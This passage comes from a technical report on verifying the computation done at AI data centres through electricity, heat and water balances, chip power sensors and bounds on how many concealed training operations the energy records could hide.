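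Averaging temperature rises across parallel cooling branches can also introduce an error, even when every sensor works perfectly. Frontier has three active branches. According to Jadhav and Liu, one takes about half the flow and warms by 13.8 K, while the other two warm by about 8 K. The plain average is 9.9 K, but weighting each branch by its flow gives 10.9 K. Multiplying the total flow by the plain average would therefore understate the heat by about 9 percent.

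Some sites record the electricity their cooling plant uses but lack flow readings. Estimating heat from that electricity is unreliable because the plant's coefficient of performance, the heat it removes divided by the electricity it uses, varies a lot in practice. *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* (2026) tested the assumption of a constant coefficient on records from Marconi100, an Italian supercomputer. A constant coefficient implies a correlation of exactly 1 between the heat from the computers and the power of the cooling plant, but the measured correlation was 0.224.

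The power a pump needs rises roughly with the cube of the flow, so Frontier's increase each May from 200 to between 350 and 400 kilograms a second should multiply pump power by five to eight. An inspector looking only at pump electricity would see that jump even though the computers were doing about as much work as before.

### The chiller check

A chiller takes heat from the chilled water and adds the work of its compressor, then passes the sum to the tower water:

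heat rejected = heat absorbed + compressor work

The inspector can use flow rates and temperatures to calculate the heat a chiller absorbs and the heat it rejects, and can read the compressor work from an electricity meter. The readings from two flow meters, four temperature sensors and a power meter then have to be consistent with one another.

Singapore requires this test for buildings with water-cooled chillers. The auditor records all seven quantities every minute for at least a week and calculates the difference between the two sides as a percentage of the heat rejected. The plant passes if the difference is within 5 percent for at least 80 percent of the readings during normal operating hours. The test checks whether the instruments are good enough for judging the plant's efficiency.

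The code includes a worked table with made-up readings. In the first minute, 84.1 litres a second of chilled water cool by 5.9 degrees, which comes to 2,079 kW, and the compressor draws 308 kW, so the tower water should receive 2,387 kW. The tower water's flow and temperatures give 2,496 kW, a difference of 4.4 percent, and the reading passes. Over the 22 minutes in the table, the differences range from −6.8 to +4.6 percent, and 18 of the 22 readings pass. When the heat and compressor power are summed over all 22 minutes before comparing, the two sides differ by 1.6 percent, because some of the scatter between minutes cancels. The same would happen in a real plant, where heat takes time to pass through the machine and the two sides never change at quite the same moment.

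The corrections matter for small plants. If the compressor's motor sits outside the refrigerant circuit, some of its heat goes into the room, so an auditor who measures 100 kW of power to a motor with 90 percent efficiency counts only 90 kW. Pumps also warm the water they move. A chilled-water pump that draws 30 kW, with 90 percent motor efficiency and 80 percent pump efficiency, adds 30 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 5.4 kW of heat.

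At the reference facility, the test would compare the 97 MW of heat rejected at the towers with the sum of 84 MW of heat from the rooms and 13 MW of metered compressor and pump power. If the temperature sensors are accurate to 0.1 K and the flow meters to 1 percent, and the water warms by 10 K on the chilled side and 6 K on the tower side, the two totals should agree to within about 2.9 MW.

Passing the test in Singapore's code would give an inspector limited assurance, because a plant whose two sides differed by a steady 4.9 percent, or nearly 5 MW at the reference facility, would pass every minute of the week. The code covers comfort cooling and exempts data centers, and the test does not apply to air-cooled chillers. An inspector can still use the method, but should total the readings over the whole balance period instead of counting how many minutes meet the limit. The test also works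 on old records, where changing one set of readings without adjusting the others to match will create a difference between the two sides.

### Air, liquid, stored heat and weather

How accurately the heat can be measured depends on what carries it. In most air-cooled halls, fans blow the warm air over coils of chilled water, so the heat ends up in a pipe where the inspector can measure it. Heat is harder to measure when a site cools its halls with outside air and blows the warm air straight out again. Carrying 80 MW with a temperature rise of 12 K takes more than 5,000 cubic metres of air a second, which passes through many fans and vents at speeds and temperatures that vary across each opening. If the airflow were known to within 5 percent and each temperature to within 0.5 K, the heat would be uncertain by nearly 8 percent, and few sites measure even that well. Many sites use outside air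 only in cool weather, so a site could have a good heat record for July and none for March.

Liquid cooling carries coolant through metal plates on the chips, so a flow meter and two temperature sensors can measure more of the heat. It is becoming standard for AI. *Energy and Thermal Efficiency*, guidance from the heating and air-conditioning engineering society ASHRAE, reports that racks of AI processors often draw 40 to 100 kW each, compared with 5 to 10 kW for older racks, and recommends liquid or liquid-assisted cooling for the AI racks. Parts without a plate still release heat into the room, so the inspector also has to measure or estimate the heat removed by air.

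The coolant is another source of error. Operators often mix glycol into the water to prevent freezing and corrosion, and the mixture carries less heat per kilogram than plain water. A building-management system calculates heat using whatever specific heat someone entered. If that value is 5 percent too high, every heat figure in the archive will be 5 percent too high, and the readings will still look smooth. An inspector should take a sample from the pipe and send it to a laboratory.

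Some sites keep tanks of chilled water as a reserve or to shift cooling to cheaper hours, which complicates the timing. A tank of 10,000 cubic metres that warms by 8 K absorbs about 93 MWh of heat. That is more than the reference facility's halls produce in an hour, but only 4.6 percent of their heat over a day and 0.15 percent over 30 days. For monthly balances, the inspector can almost ignore the tank, or just read its temperature at the start and end. Hourly comparisons have to include the heat the tank absorbs or releases.

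Weather has little direct effect on the heat balance of a site this dense. Sunshine on the roof and leakage through the walls probably amount to a few hundred kilowatts. The indirect effect is larger, because compressors work harder in hot weather and raise total electricity use even when computing stays the same. Weather also limits which tower water temperatures are plausible. A cooling tower can cool water only to a few degrees above the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth in moving air. Jadhav and Liu assume a gap of 4 °C at Frontier. Anyone can look up the wet-bulb temperature for a past date at a nearby weather station, so a log that shows tower water colder than the wet-bulb temperature needs explaining.

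### How closely real plants agree

Frontier has some of the best published records for testing this balance, but its electricity and heat match less closely than calculations based on the instruments suggest. Brewer and colleagues divided the heat that the water removed by the power the computer drew and got 0.945, so 5.5 percent of the electricity was not measured as heat in the water. It may have left through the air in the room, or some of it may be measurement error, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell which. In the reference facility's chilled water, the same percentage gap would be 4.6 MW.

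The balance can still be useful if the gap is steady. If the ratio stays close to 0.945 every month, the inspector can treat the missing part as a known loss and look for departures from it. In October, the inspector can no longer measure what happened in March, but the plant is still running. The inspector can therefore measure the ratio over a few weeks with trusted instruments and apply it to the March records, provided that the equipment and cooling settings have not changed. The accuracy of the check then depends on how much the ratio drifts, which should be less than its distance from 1.

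The ratio also depends on the coolant. Brewer and colleagues' formula for the heat carried by the loop through the racks uses the density and specific heat of water. According to Jadhav and Liu, this loop contains a mixture of water and glycol, which carries about a tenth less heat per litre per degree than water does. If the telemetry used the figures for water, the true ratio would be nearer 0.85 than 0.945.

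Jadhav and Liu found a related problem in the Frontier dataset. Its heat figures, which had looked like measurements, were calculated by multiplying flow by temperature rise and a fixed specific heat of 3,709 J/(kg·K), the same in all 49,869 records. Predicting temperatures from these figures with the same constant would only have reproduced the dataset's own formula. They therefore used 3,500 J/(kg·K), a standard value for a half-and-half mixture, to predict the return temperature in each of the three branches over the whole year. The scatter was 2.0 to 2.7 percent, and the average bias was +1.7 to +2.4 percent.

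These errors look small because they are percentages of the return temperature in degrees Celsius, whose zero point is unrelated to the heat carried. As a share of the temperature rise, which determines the heat, the bias is about 6 percent in every branch, matching the ratio of 3,709 to 3,500. The year of data therefore mostly reflects the difference between these two constants. It is also unclear which fluid the loop contains. Jadhav and Liu describe it as pure water, and with a specific heat of about 4,180, the same readings would give 13 percent more heat than the dataset reports.

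Brewer and colleagues also tested their cooling model on about 24 hours of records from April 2024, and its PUE came within 1.4 percent of the PUE from telemetry. Frontier's PUE is about 1.05 for most of the year, so everything apart from the computers uses about 5 percent as much power as they do. A 1.4 percent error in the PUE could therefore mean that the model was off by more than a quarter of that overhead. The test also took its heat input from the water loop, so it did not compare heat with separately metered electricity.

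They did check their electrical model against metered power. The model added up the power of every processor, memory module and network card, then added conversion losses. Its total came within 2.1 percent of the measured power when the machine was idle, 4.7 percent during a standard benchmark and 3.1 percent at peak power. An inspector might use a parts list in the same way to estimate power where a meter is missing.

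The two papers' figures appear to disagree. Brewer and colleagues report average electricity use of 16.9 MW between September 2023 and March 2024, which at their ratio of heat to electricity would mean about 16 MW of heat. Jadhav and Liu describe a heat load of 7 to 12 MW throughout 2023. This isn't a failed balance, because the periods overlap by only four months, the 16.9 MW came from the model rather than directly from a meter, and the heat record had been filtered. An inspector who saw two such figures in a facility history would have to find out why they differ before suspecting anyone.

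The filter itself is a problem for a balance, which has to total every hour. Jadhav and Liu removed records with sensor faults, maintenance shutdowns, physically impossible values or a heat load above 15 MW, although they put Frontier's waste heat at up to 28 MW. They kept 47,186 records. A full year at ten-minute intervals has 52,560, so about a tenth of the year is missing because of gaps and filtering. The missing records do little harm to a model of a cooling system, but an inspector would especially want the hours of highest load. Filling the gaps with averages adds an uncertainty that no accuracy class covers.

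ASHRAE's guideline for calibrated building models allows an average bias of up to 10 percent in hourly data. Building engineers seldom need a tighter limit, but at the reference facility that bias would be 10 MW. An inspector should therefore not rely on a claim that a site's cooling model "passed validation" unless it comes with the error figures.

On this evidence, electricity and heat should agree to about 2 percent at a site with well-kept instruments, a known coolant and a temperature rise near 10 K. With the records an inspector is likely to find, 5 percent seems a more realistic starting point, though a few weeks of on-site calibration might reduce it considerably.

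### Water

A cooling tower loses water in three ways, and the operator has to replace all of it:

make-up = evaporation + blowdown + drift

Make-up is the fresh water that enters the cooling tower, blowdown is the water that operators drain to limit salt buildup, and drift is the spray that the air carries off. Modern towers keep drift to a few thousandths of a percent of the circulating water, so the inspector can usually ignore it.

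Evaporating a kilogram of water at tower temperatures takes about 2.4 MJ, and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 MJ, so about 1.5 litres evaporate for every kilowatt-hour of heat if all of it leaves that way. Blowdown follows from the salts. Let n be the cycles of concentration, meaning how many times saltier the tower water is than the fresh water. Once the concentration is steady, the salt that enters with the make-up must equal the salt that leaves with the blowdown, which means that blowdown is make-up divided by n. Ignoring drift, this gives

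make-up = evaporation × n / (n − 1)

On an average day, the reference facility's towers reject 97 MW for 24 hours, or 2,328 MWh. At 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, about 3.5 million litres evaporate. If n is 4, make-up is four-thirds of that, about 4.7 million litres, and the 1.2 million litres that don't evaporate are drained from the towers. This make-up volume is towards the lower end of the 4.3 to 7 million litres a day implied by the range Baker and colleagues cite.

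An inspector has to work in the other direction, estimating heat from the water bill, and the uncertainties compound. Suppose the bill shows 4.7 million litres for the day, but the inspector knows only that n was between 3 and 6. The site may also have lost some heat by warming the air in the tower, which uses no water and matters most in cold weather. If between 80 and 100 percent of the heat left by evaporation, the bill is consistent with about 86 to 135 MW of heat. On a hot, dry day, evaporation can exceed 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour of the site's heat because it also cools the incoming air.

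Better records narrow this range. Salty water conducts electricity better than fresh water, and operators log the conductivity to control the blowdown, so the log gives n fairly directly. A meter on the drain makes n unnecessary. If both water meters are good to 2 percent, the evaporation is known to about 3 percent. The inspector then has to use the weather and the tower's airflow to calculate how much of the heat left by evaporation, which is likely to be the largest source of error. The inspector must also subtract other uses of water from the total. Draining and refilling a two-million-litre basin for cleaning adds nearly half a day's normal consumption, and humidifiers, lawns and leaks may be on the same bill.

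So a water record can expose a large falsehood but not a missing 5 MW. If the facility history put the average heat at 50 MW, the towers should have needed about 2.4 million litres of water a day with n at 4, and no reasonable combination of salt and weather would explain a bill for twice as much. Water would have little weight in a statistical combination with electricity and heat, but the water company's meter would be a separate source.

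This check does not work for many newer designs, which use dry coolers instead of evaporating water. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans blowing outdoor air over pipes that hold the warm liquid in a closed loop. ASHRAE recommends closed-loop dry coolers over open towers to reduce or eliminate water use. It notes that liquid cooling helps because chips on cold plates can run with warmer water, which outdoor air can cool for more of the year. Such a site uses water for little more than toilets, cleaning and occasional top-ups, so its water bill is about the same whether the computers are busy or idle.

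Climate limits dry cooling because a dry cooler cannot bring the liquid below the temperature of the surrounding air, whereas a cooling tower can approach the lower wet-bulb temperature. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) simulated a dry cooler in Tampa, Florida, that could not hold a supply temperature of 32 °C in summer. Sites in hot places may therefore add chillers or spray water on the coolers during the hottest hours. Spraying restores a water record, but that record mainly reflects the number of hot hours.

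Without a useful water record, the only evidence for the heat is the operator's own flow and temperature logs. A site that sells its waste heat is an exception, since a district heating company will normally meter what it buys. However, waste heat can be hard to sell. *Energy dataset of Frontier supercomputer for waste heat recovery* reports that Frontier's waste heat is 30 to 38 °C, which causes compatibility problems with standard heating systems. A buyer's invoices also cover only the heat it took, which may be very little in summer.

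## Converting energy into computation

With a successful energy balance, the inspector can estimate how much energy the computers used, perhaps to within 2 to 5 percent. But limits on AI training are expressed in operations, so the inspector must then convert joules into FLOP. This conversion is the least certain step, because the energy an operation takes depends on how the chip carries it out, and the operator controls most of the conditions.

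NVIDIA's published peak for the H100 is 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit number formats, so the reference facility's roughly 77,000 accelerators could perform at most about 2.0 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. At 20 percent utilization they would perform 3.9 × 10²⁵, and at 50 percent 9.9 × 10²⁵. Either total is plausible for a site whose computers used 57,600 MWh.

### The power model

In symbols, the power model that Kimpson and colleagues use is

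P = r × F + P₀

A chip's power draw is P = rF + P₀, where P is the power in watts, r the energy per operation in joules, F the number of operations per second and P₀ the overhead. Suppose a chip draws 380 W, of which 80 W is overhead. The other 300 W could support 150 trillion operations per second at 2 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), or 250 trillion at 1.2 picojoules. A power meter gives the same reading in both cases. A month of readings doesn't distinguish them either, because the total energy still depends on r and F only through their product.

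The energy per operation comes from the way transistors work. Whenever a circuit switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance, and the energy this takes grows with the square of the voltage:

r = α × (C / N) × V²

In this formula, α is the share of the circuitry that switches in one clock cycle, C is the total capacitance, N is the number of operations per cycle, and V is the supply voltage. Clock speed does not appear because a faster clock raises power and operation rate by the same factor. It still matters indirectly, because a chip needs a higher voltage to run faster.

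The number format has the largest effect on energy use, since multiplying 32-bit numbers takes far more circuitry than multiplying 8-bit ones. The data values also matter, because a multiplier switches fewer transistors when its inputs barely change from one cycle to the next. Fetching numbers from distant memory takes more energy than fetching them from nearby memory.

To see how large these effects are, Kimpson and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100 in 60 variants, combining five formats, six kinds of data and two memory arrangements. They divided the measured energy by the number of operations, which is fixed by the size of the matrices, and got between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules per operation. A kilowatt-hour could therefore power as few as 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations or as many as 4.6 × 10¹⁸. Format alone accounted for a factor of 13.5, data values for 1.88 and memory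 arrangement for 1.04. They could not set the clock on the computing platform, so they could not measure the effect of voltage. They assume a factor of about 1.5 because supply voltages vary by roughly 10 percent either side of 1 V, and (1.1/0.9)² ≈ 1.5.

If the inspector knows that the work ran in a 16-bit format, the range narrows to 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. This is still a factor of two, a much larger uncertainty than any in the electrical or thermal balance.

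The small effect of memory is specific to this test, which did a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetched. Other workloads do much less arithmetic per number. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) measured almost 3,000 training runs on six models of GPU, the chip type used for most AI accelerators. It compared power with model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the operations the model mathematically requires divided by what the chip could do at its peak. When an A100 trained on one example at a time, its MFU averaged 0.4 percent and it drew 189 W. With 128 examples at a time, its MFU was 28.1 percent and it drew 307 W. Utilization rose about 70-fold and power only 1.6-fold, because with a single example the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

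Much inference also does little arithmetic relative to the data it moves. A language model that writes text one token at a time, for example, has to fetch a great deal of data for each token. Enskat and Wiesner expect their method to lose its predictive power on such workloads. An operator who declares a month of inference is therefore declaring few operations for a lot of energy. This may be true, and the energy total alone gives the inspector little reason to doubt it.

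### How much work the energy total could hide

Kimpson and colleagues ask how many undeclared operations a machine could have performed without drawing a suspicious amount of energy. They express the answer as a fraction of the machine's capacity, which is its peak rate in the declared format multiplied by the length of the period. A value of 0.5 would mean that the undeclared operations could equal half the number the machine could have performed in that format.

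The calculation assumes that nobody forged the meter readings and that the declared work ran. If some of that work did not run, the energy set aside for it could have powered other work, which the bound would not cover. The main result also requires a separate protocol to confirm that the declared work ran in its declared format, here 16-bit.

An inspector who doesn't know the exact energy per operation has to accept any total that honest work could explain. The highest acceptable total is the declared work at its most expensive, plus the highest plausible overhead. If the work was in fact cheap and the overhead low, the difference is energy that could have gone to hidden operations. Let D be the number of declared operations and H the number of hidden ones. Then

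H ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × D + ΔE₀] / r_hidden

where r_high and r_low are the limits on the energy per declared operation, ΔE₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead energy, and r_hidden is the lowest energy at which the chip could perform an extra operation. Dividing by the machine's capacity turns this into a straight line:

energy limit = s × h + b

Here h is the declared work as a fraction of capacity. The slope s is the uncertainty in the cost of a declared operation divided by the lowest cost of a hidden one. The 16-bit measurements gave 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules for the declared work. For the hidden work, Kimpson and colleagues measured how much the energy rose as they added operations to a fixed period, and took 0.51 picojoules as the lower limit. This is less than the average energy per operation, because the machine pays for its leakage and idle circuits whether or not it does the extra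 work. The slope is therefore

s = (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 = 2.14

The term b comes from the overhead. An idle A100 drew between 62.9 and 96.2 W, depending on what it had just been doing. Allowing 5 percent for the sensor at both ends widens this to between 59.8 and 101.0 W, a spread of 41.2 W. At 0.51 picojoules per operation and a peak of 312 trillion operations a second, this gives

b = 41.2 W / (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) = 0.26

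Hidden work also needs time on the chip. If the declared work uses a fraction h of the machine's capacity, at most 1 − h of the period is left. An A100 can perform 8-bit operations at twice its 16-bit rate, so the capacity limit is 2 × (1 − h). The bound is the smaller of the two limits.

| Declared share of capacity, h | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Bound on hidden work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
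| 0.25 | 0.79 | 1.50 | 0.79 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

More declared work gives hidden work more cover but leaves it less time. The worst case for the inspector is where the two limits meet:

2 × (s + b) / (s + 2) = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) = 1.16

In the worst case, the meter readings are consistent with hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's full 16-bit capacity. The value can exceed 1 because the hidden operations may use the faster format. Normal operation is close to this worst case. Training commonly reaches about half of a chip's peak, and at h = 0.5 the bound is 1.0.

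The figure of 1.16 is probably pessimistic. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work can all reach their most favourable limits in the same period, and Kimpson and colleagues do not show that a real schedule can do this. It also uses published peak rates. At the rates their own programs reached, the bound would be 0.91. But in matched-energy tests on an A100, the meter missed work equal to at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity, so the true maximum for that chip lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

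### Tightening the bound

A verifier who knows more than the energy total and the format can do much better, at least in theory. Kimpson and colleagues add conditions one at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

The first step is to learn the clock speed and where the chip keeps its data. This would remove the uncertainty from voltage and memory, but Kimpson and colleagues calculate no new bound for this step, partly because they never measured the effect of voltage. No verifier can get this information today. The chip could report its own clock in a way that outsiders can trust, the facility could lock its clocks, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the clock from the chip's electromagnetic emissions, but none of these methods is ready to deploy. For past months, the inspector would have to rely on whatever clock readings the operator had logged.

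Next, the verifier re-runs the declared work on trusted hardware and measures the energy used. This replaces the range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules with a single measured value, plus a small allowance for differences between the verifier's chips and the operator's. With an allowance of 0.05 picojoules, the bound falls to 0.34. Measurements on three more A100s were within 2 to 3 percent of the original card's, so this allowance is reasonable for chips of the same model. For different chips, firmware or cooling, it is a guess, and an allowance of 0.2 picojoules would raise the bound to about 0.54. This method also depends on the clock reading that nobody can yet supply. Without that reading, re-running the work provides almost no benefit because the bound stays at about 1.

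The largest improvement comes from an assumption about how much energy the hidden work uses. The floor of 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which isn't useful work. Kimpson and colleagues also measured a single layer of a real language model, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, with its numbers compressed to 8 bits. In the two configurations they tried, each added operation took at least 2.53 picojoules. If hidden work uses at least that much, each joule of unexplained energy can power only a fifth as many operations, and the bound falls to 0.071. They caution that this isn't a minimum for all useful computation. An inspector would need to know the least energy per operation that useful training requires on the chips in question, and two configurations of one layer are not enough to establish that.

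The last step narrows the range of possible overhead. A chip that has been working throughout the period, with its data in memory, must draw more power than one that hasn't been started (the cold state). Excluding the cold state reduces the spread in overhead from 41.2 to 31.3 W, which lowers the bound to 0.059. Most of the remaining bound still comes from the overhead, so a trusted on-site reading of it would halve the bound again, to about 0.030.

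A separate assumption is that a developer secretly training a frontier model would use 16-bit numbers for the hidden work as well. Each hidden operation then takes more energy, and the developer loses the advantage of the faster format. On its own, this assumption lowers 1.16 to 0.66, and together with re-running the declared work it lowers 0.34 to 0.23. Kimpson and colleagues consider it reasonable because they do not think training in 8-bit integers is a practical way to produce such a model. It seems safer than the assumed floor of 2.53 picojoules, though low-precision training methods have been improving.

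### From one chip to a facility

All these figures describe a single A100. No version of the bound exists for a whole facility, and Kimpson and colleagues leave it as an open question. Each chip has its own capacity limit and level of use, and the operator decides how to spread the declared work among the chips. The chips also share power supplies and cooling, so a site meter records energy that no chip's sensor measures, which adds to the uncertainty in the overhead. At the reference facility, a 5 percent error in the 80 MW of IT power would be 52 W per accelerator, more than the whole 41.2 W spread on the A100.

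The fractions still give a sense of scale. If the lowest bound, 0.059, did apply to the reference facility, about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations could be hidden in 30 days. That is roughly the figure Wasil and colleagues gave for training the most powerful systems of 2024. An energy total might therefore not rule out a run of that size, even under conditions that no inspector can currently meet. It would be more useful for enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ operations, provided that the inspector could add up all the months and sites involved.

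### Estimates from ordinary workloads

A smaller experiment from 2026 looks much more encouraging. One researcher used a workstation with two V100s, an older NVIDIA chip, to test whether an outsider could estimate the number of operations in a training run without seeing the code. The estimator used the chips' power readings, their memory activity and the traffic on the link between them. In its simplest form, it subtracted the idle and overhead energy from the total and divided the rest by a fixed energy per operation. This is the power model above, solved for the number of operations with r held constant.

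The researcher generated 91 configurations of a language-model training script, varying the size and shape of the model and the amount of data per step. The researcher excluded three because they left the chips idle too much of the time, leaving 88 with ten recorded runs each. For each of 200 random splits, the researcher fitted the estimator's constants on two-thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest. The correct values came from software that counts operations from the dimensions of each matrix.

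A linear estimator had a median error of 15.1 percent with all three signals and 12.9 percent with power alone. Apparently the other two signals added more noise than information. This helps an inspector, because power is much easier to measure from outside than traffic between chips. A small neural network that used all three signals and the duration of the run reduced the error to 10.4 percent.

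The researcher then simulated a dishonest developer without changing the estimators. The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25 percent, and in the worst configuration the estimate was 41 percent too low. The neural network had been the most accurate on ordinary workloads, but its error grew the most. In some tests, the monitoring program misidentified where one job ended and the next began. This problem affects an energy account less because the account totals everything in the balance period. One person designed both the estimators and the attacks, so a determined outsider might have found a more effective attack.

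One experiment estimated computation to within about 10 percent, while another found that a whole machine's worth could go unnoticed. The results differ because the first experiment tested a narrower set of conditions. All the work on its V100s was 16-bit training of a familiar kind, on chips that were busy at least 80 percent of the time. This excluded the effect of number format, by far the largest source of variation on the A100, and memory-bound work, for which power is a poor guide to computation. The estimator had also been calibrated on the same two chips. Most importantly, each energy total belonged to a single job, so no second workload could account for part of it. The median error under these conditions was 10.4 percent, so half of the errors were larger.

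Kimpson and colleagues calculate the most that someone free to choose the work could hide. They also express this amount as a fraction of the machine's capacity. On that scale, a 10.4 percent error in a job that uses 40 percent of capacity is only about 0.04. The two experiments broadly agree once a wider range of work is permitted. On the A100, 16-bit work alone varied by a third either side of the middle of its range, close to the largest errors on the V100s.

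Enskat and Wiesner's results fall between the two. A single straight line through all their A100 runs predicted the chip's power from its utilization with an average error of 11 percent. When they fitted a separate line for each combination of chip, number format and batch size (the number of examples the chip processes together), the error dropped to about 1 percent, close to the variation between repeated measurements. They fitted and tested these lines on the same data, and each run used only one chip, so the error would probably be larger on a real cluster. Still, their results suggest most of the uncertainty in cooperative training comes from not knowing how the work ran.

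It is better for the inspector to predict energy use from the declared computation and compare it with the meter than to infer computation from the metered energy, because a small error in power can become a large error in computation. Each extra percentage point of utilization added 4.49 W to the A100's power on average. An 11 percent error at 307 W is about 34 W, which corresponds to 7.5 points of utilization, or more than a quarter of the computation on a chip running at 28 percent. To predict the energy, the inspector needs the formats and batch sizes as well as the operation counts. A large gap between the prediction and the meter could reveal a mistake or a crude omission. Close agreement would support an honest operator's history, but it would not prove that no hidden run took place, because the operator also supplies the details that make the prediction accurate.

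### Power readings from the chips themselves

Many of these results depend on power sensors built into the chips. An operator may have months of readings from these sensors, which supplement the switchboard meters by showing which machines were busy. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested the sensors' reliability on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and compared the readings from about 20 of those GPUs with an external meter.

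NVIDIA's documentation gave an accuracy of 5 W, but Yang and colleagues found that the error was proportional to the power and usually within 5 percent, or up to 35 W on a 700 W chip. The error probably comes from the small resistor that measures the current, whose resistance differs slightly from card to card. On any one card, the relationship between reported and true power was almost perfectly linear. An inspector who calibrated a card in October could therefore correct readings from March with some confidence, as long as they came from the same card.

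Calibrating all 77,000 cards would take too long, but it may not be necessary with so many, because independent errors would nearly cancel in the total, as with the rack meters. Yang and colleagues caution that averaging over many cards might remove the error but doesn't guarantee it, since a shared error would remain. At 700 W each, the accelerators in the reference facility would draw 54 MW at full power, so a shared error of 5 percent would be 2.7 MW. Calibrating a random sample of a few hundred cards would show whether the facility has such an error.

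The sensors also measure only part of the time. On the A100 and H100, the software reports a new value every 100 milliseconds, but that value covers only the last 25. When the chip alternated between high and low power every 100 milliseconds, energy measurements on an A100 varied by up to 30 percent, depending on which part of the cycle the sensor measured. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) summarizes this work as showing that the sensors under-report energy, but Yang and colleagues found that the error can go either way. Over a month of varied work, measuring a quarter of the time yields a very large sample, so the average should be much more accurate than any short measurement.

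How to interpret an old power reading can also depend on the software. Driver updates in 2023 changed the averaging time on several GPU models from one second to a tenth of a second and later back, and the H100 offers both a one-second and a 25-millisecond average. An inspector comparing logs from different months needs to know which driver and setting produced them. The averaging time matters less for energy totals than for the shape of the power curve, which methods for recognizing training rely on.

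The power supplies in the racks also provide power readings. According to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), these tend to overstate the true rack power when compared with an oscilloscope. An inspector who did not correct them would overestimate the energy the servers had for computation, and might suspect hidden work where there was none.

Kimpson and colleagues measured energy with an A100's built-in counter. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for that counter, so they used the 5 percent figure from the documentation for much older chips. A facility's own meters could be more accurate.

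### Checking the declared number of operations

The energy has to be compared with a declared number of operations, which can be wrong even if the operator is honest. Developers usually estimate this number from the design of the model instead of counting operations one by one. For an ordinary dense language model, the formula is roughly six operations per parameter for every word-piece of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion word-pieces would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. More complicated designs need different formulas, and the software may not have been updated to match.

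*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared such calculations with counters inside NVIDIA's chips. The chips' tensor cores, which are circuits built for matrix multiplication, do nearly all the arithmetic in AI training. A counter records the share of clock cycles in which they are active. Multiplying this share by the ratio of the actual clock speed to the maximum gives an estimate of utilization. If the tensor cores of an H100 are active in 40 percent of cycles at 1,500 MHz, out of a maximum of 1,830 MHz, the estimate is 0.40 × 1,500 / 1,830, or about 33 percent. That is 324 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

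Pedersen and colleagues tested this method on matrix multiplications of known size. The hardware pads matrices to fit its fixed block sizes, so it performs more operations than the mathematics requires, typically 2 to 3 percent more for large, well-aligned matrices. After correction for the padding, their estimates were within 2 percentage points of the true utilization in at least 95 percent of the tests for every chip and format.

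The training software and the counters agreed less closely on real training jobs. Across 608 jobs at a commercial cluster, average utilization was 25.1 percent according to the software and 25.0 percent according to the counters. This is reassuring for a site total, but the averages matched only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The average difference for a single job was 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the utilization, and the correlation between the two figures was only 0.53. It rose to 0.78 after Pedersen and colleagues excluded 82 jobs in which the software had miscounted operations. Agreement was generally better for the largest jobs. The average difference was below 5 points in every group of jobs with 768 or more GPUs, and a concealed training run would probably use at least that many.

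In one of the miscounted jobs, which used 288 GPUs, the software reported a utilization of 54 percent, while the counters showed 26 percent. The software's formula ignored that parts of the model worked on compressed data, so it overcounted operations about threefold. Correcting it lowered the reported figure to 18 percent, still well below the counters' 26 percent. Pedersen and colleagues attribute the large differences to the software's formulas, but the formula does not seem to explain the whole difference in this case.

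Reported figures can also be too low. For a video model trained on 256 GPUs, the reported figure was 26 percent, while the counters showed 34 percent. The training software had discarded intermediate results to save memory and calculated them again later. The formula had omitted this repeated work, and including it raised the figure to 33 percent. Repeating the calculation takes a third more operations without training the model any further, so an agreement has to specify whether its limit applies to the operations the model requires or to those the chips perform, which determine the energy used.

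An inflated declaration is the more serious error for an inspector because it makes unexplained energy use look explained. If the reference facility declared 6 × 10²⁵ operations for a month but its formula overcounted by a factor of three, the real figure would be 2 × 10²⁵. The energy attributed to the other 4 × 10²⁵ operations might have gone to inefficient but honest work, or to a run left out of the history. The inspector should therefore obtain the model's design and recalculate the operations rather than accept the software's total.

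Counter readings can help with this if the operator has kept them. In the production study, the monitoring system collected them every 30 seconds. For 77,000 accelerators over 30 days, that is about 6.7 billion readings for each quantity, so many sites probably keep only averages or delete the data early. The counters also depend on chips and software that the operator controls. Kimpson and colleagues point out that using them against a dishonest operator would require tamper-resistant ways of reading them, which do not yet exist. Until then, an inspector should treat counter logs like any other records the operator's staff can edit, and test them against a power meter whose readings are protected from tampering by the staff.

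## How large a discrepancy a concealed training run leaves

An inspector can estimate how much electricity a training run of a given size would have used, and so roughly how large a gap to look for. Kimpson and colleagues found that the reverse calculation, inferring operations from energy, gives only a loose limit.

Suppose the reference facility's H100s carry out a concealed run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a 16-bit format, at 40 percent of their peak of 989 trillion operations a second. The time needed is

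10²⁶ / (0.40 × 989 × 10¹² × 3,600) ≈ 70 million accelerator-hours

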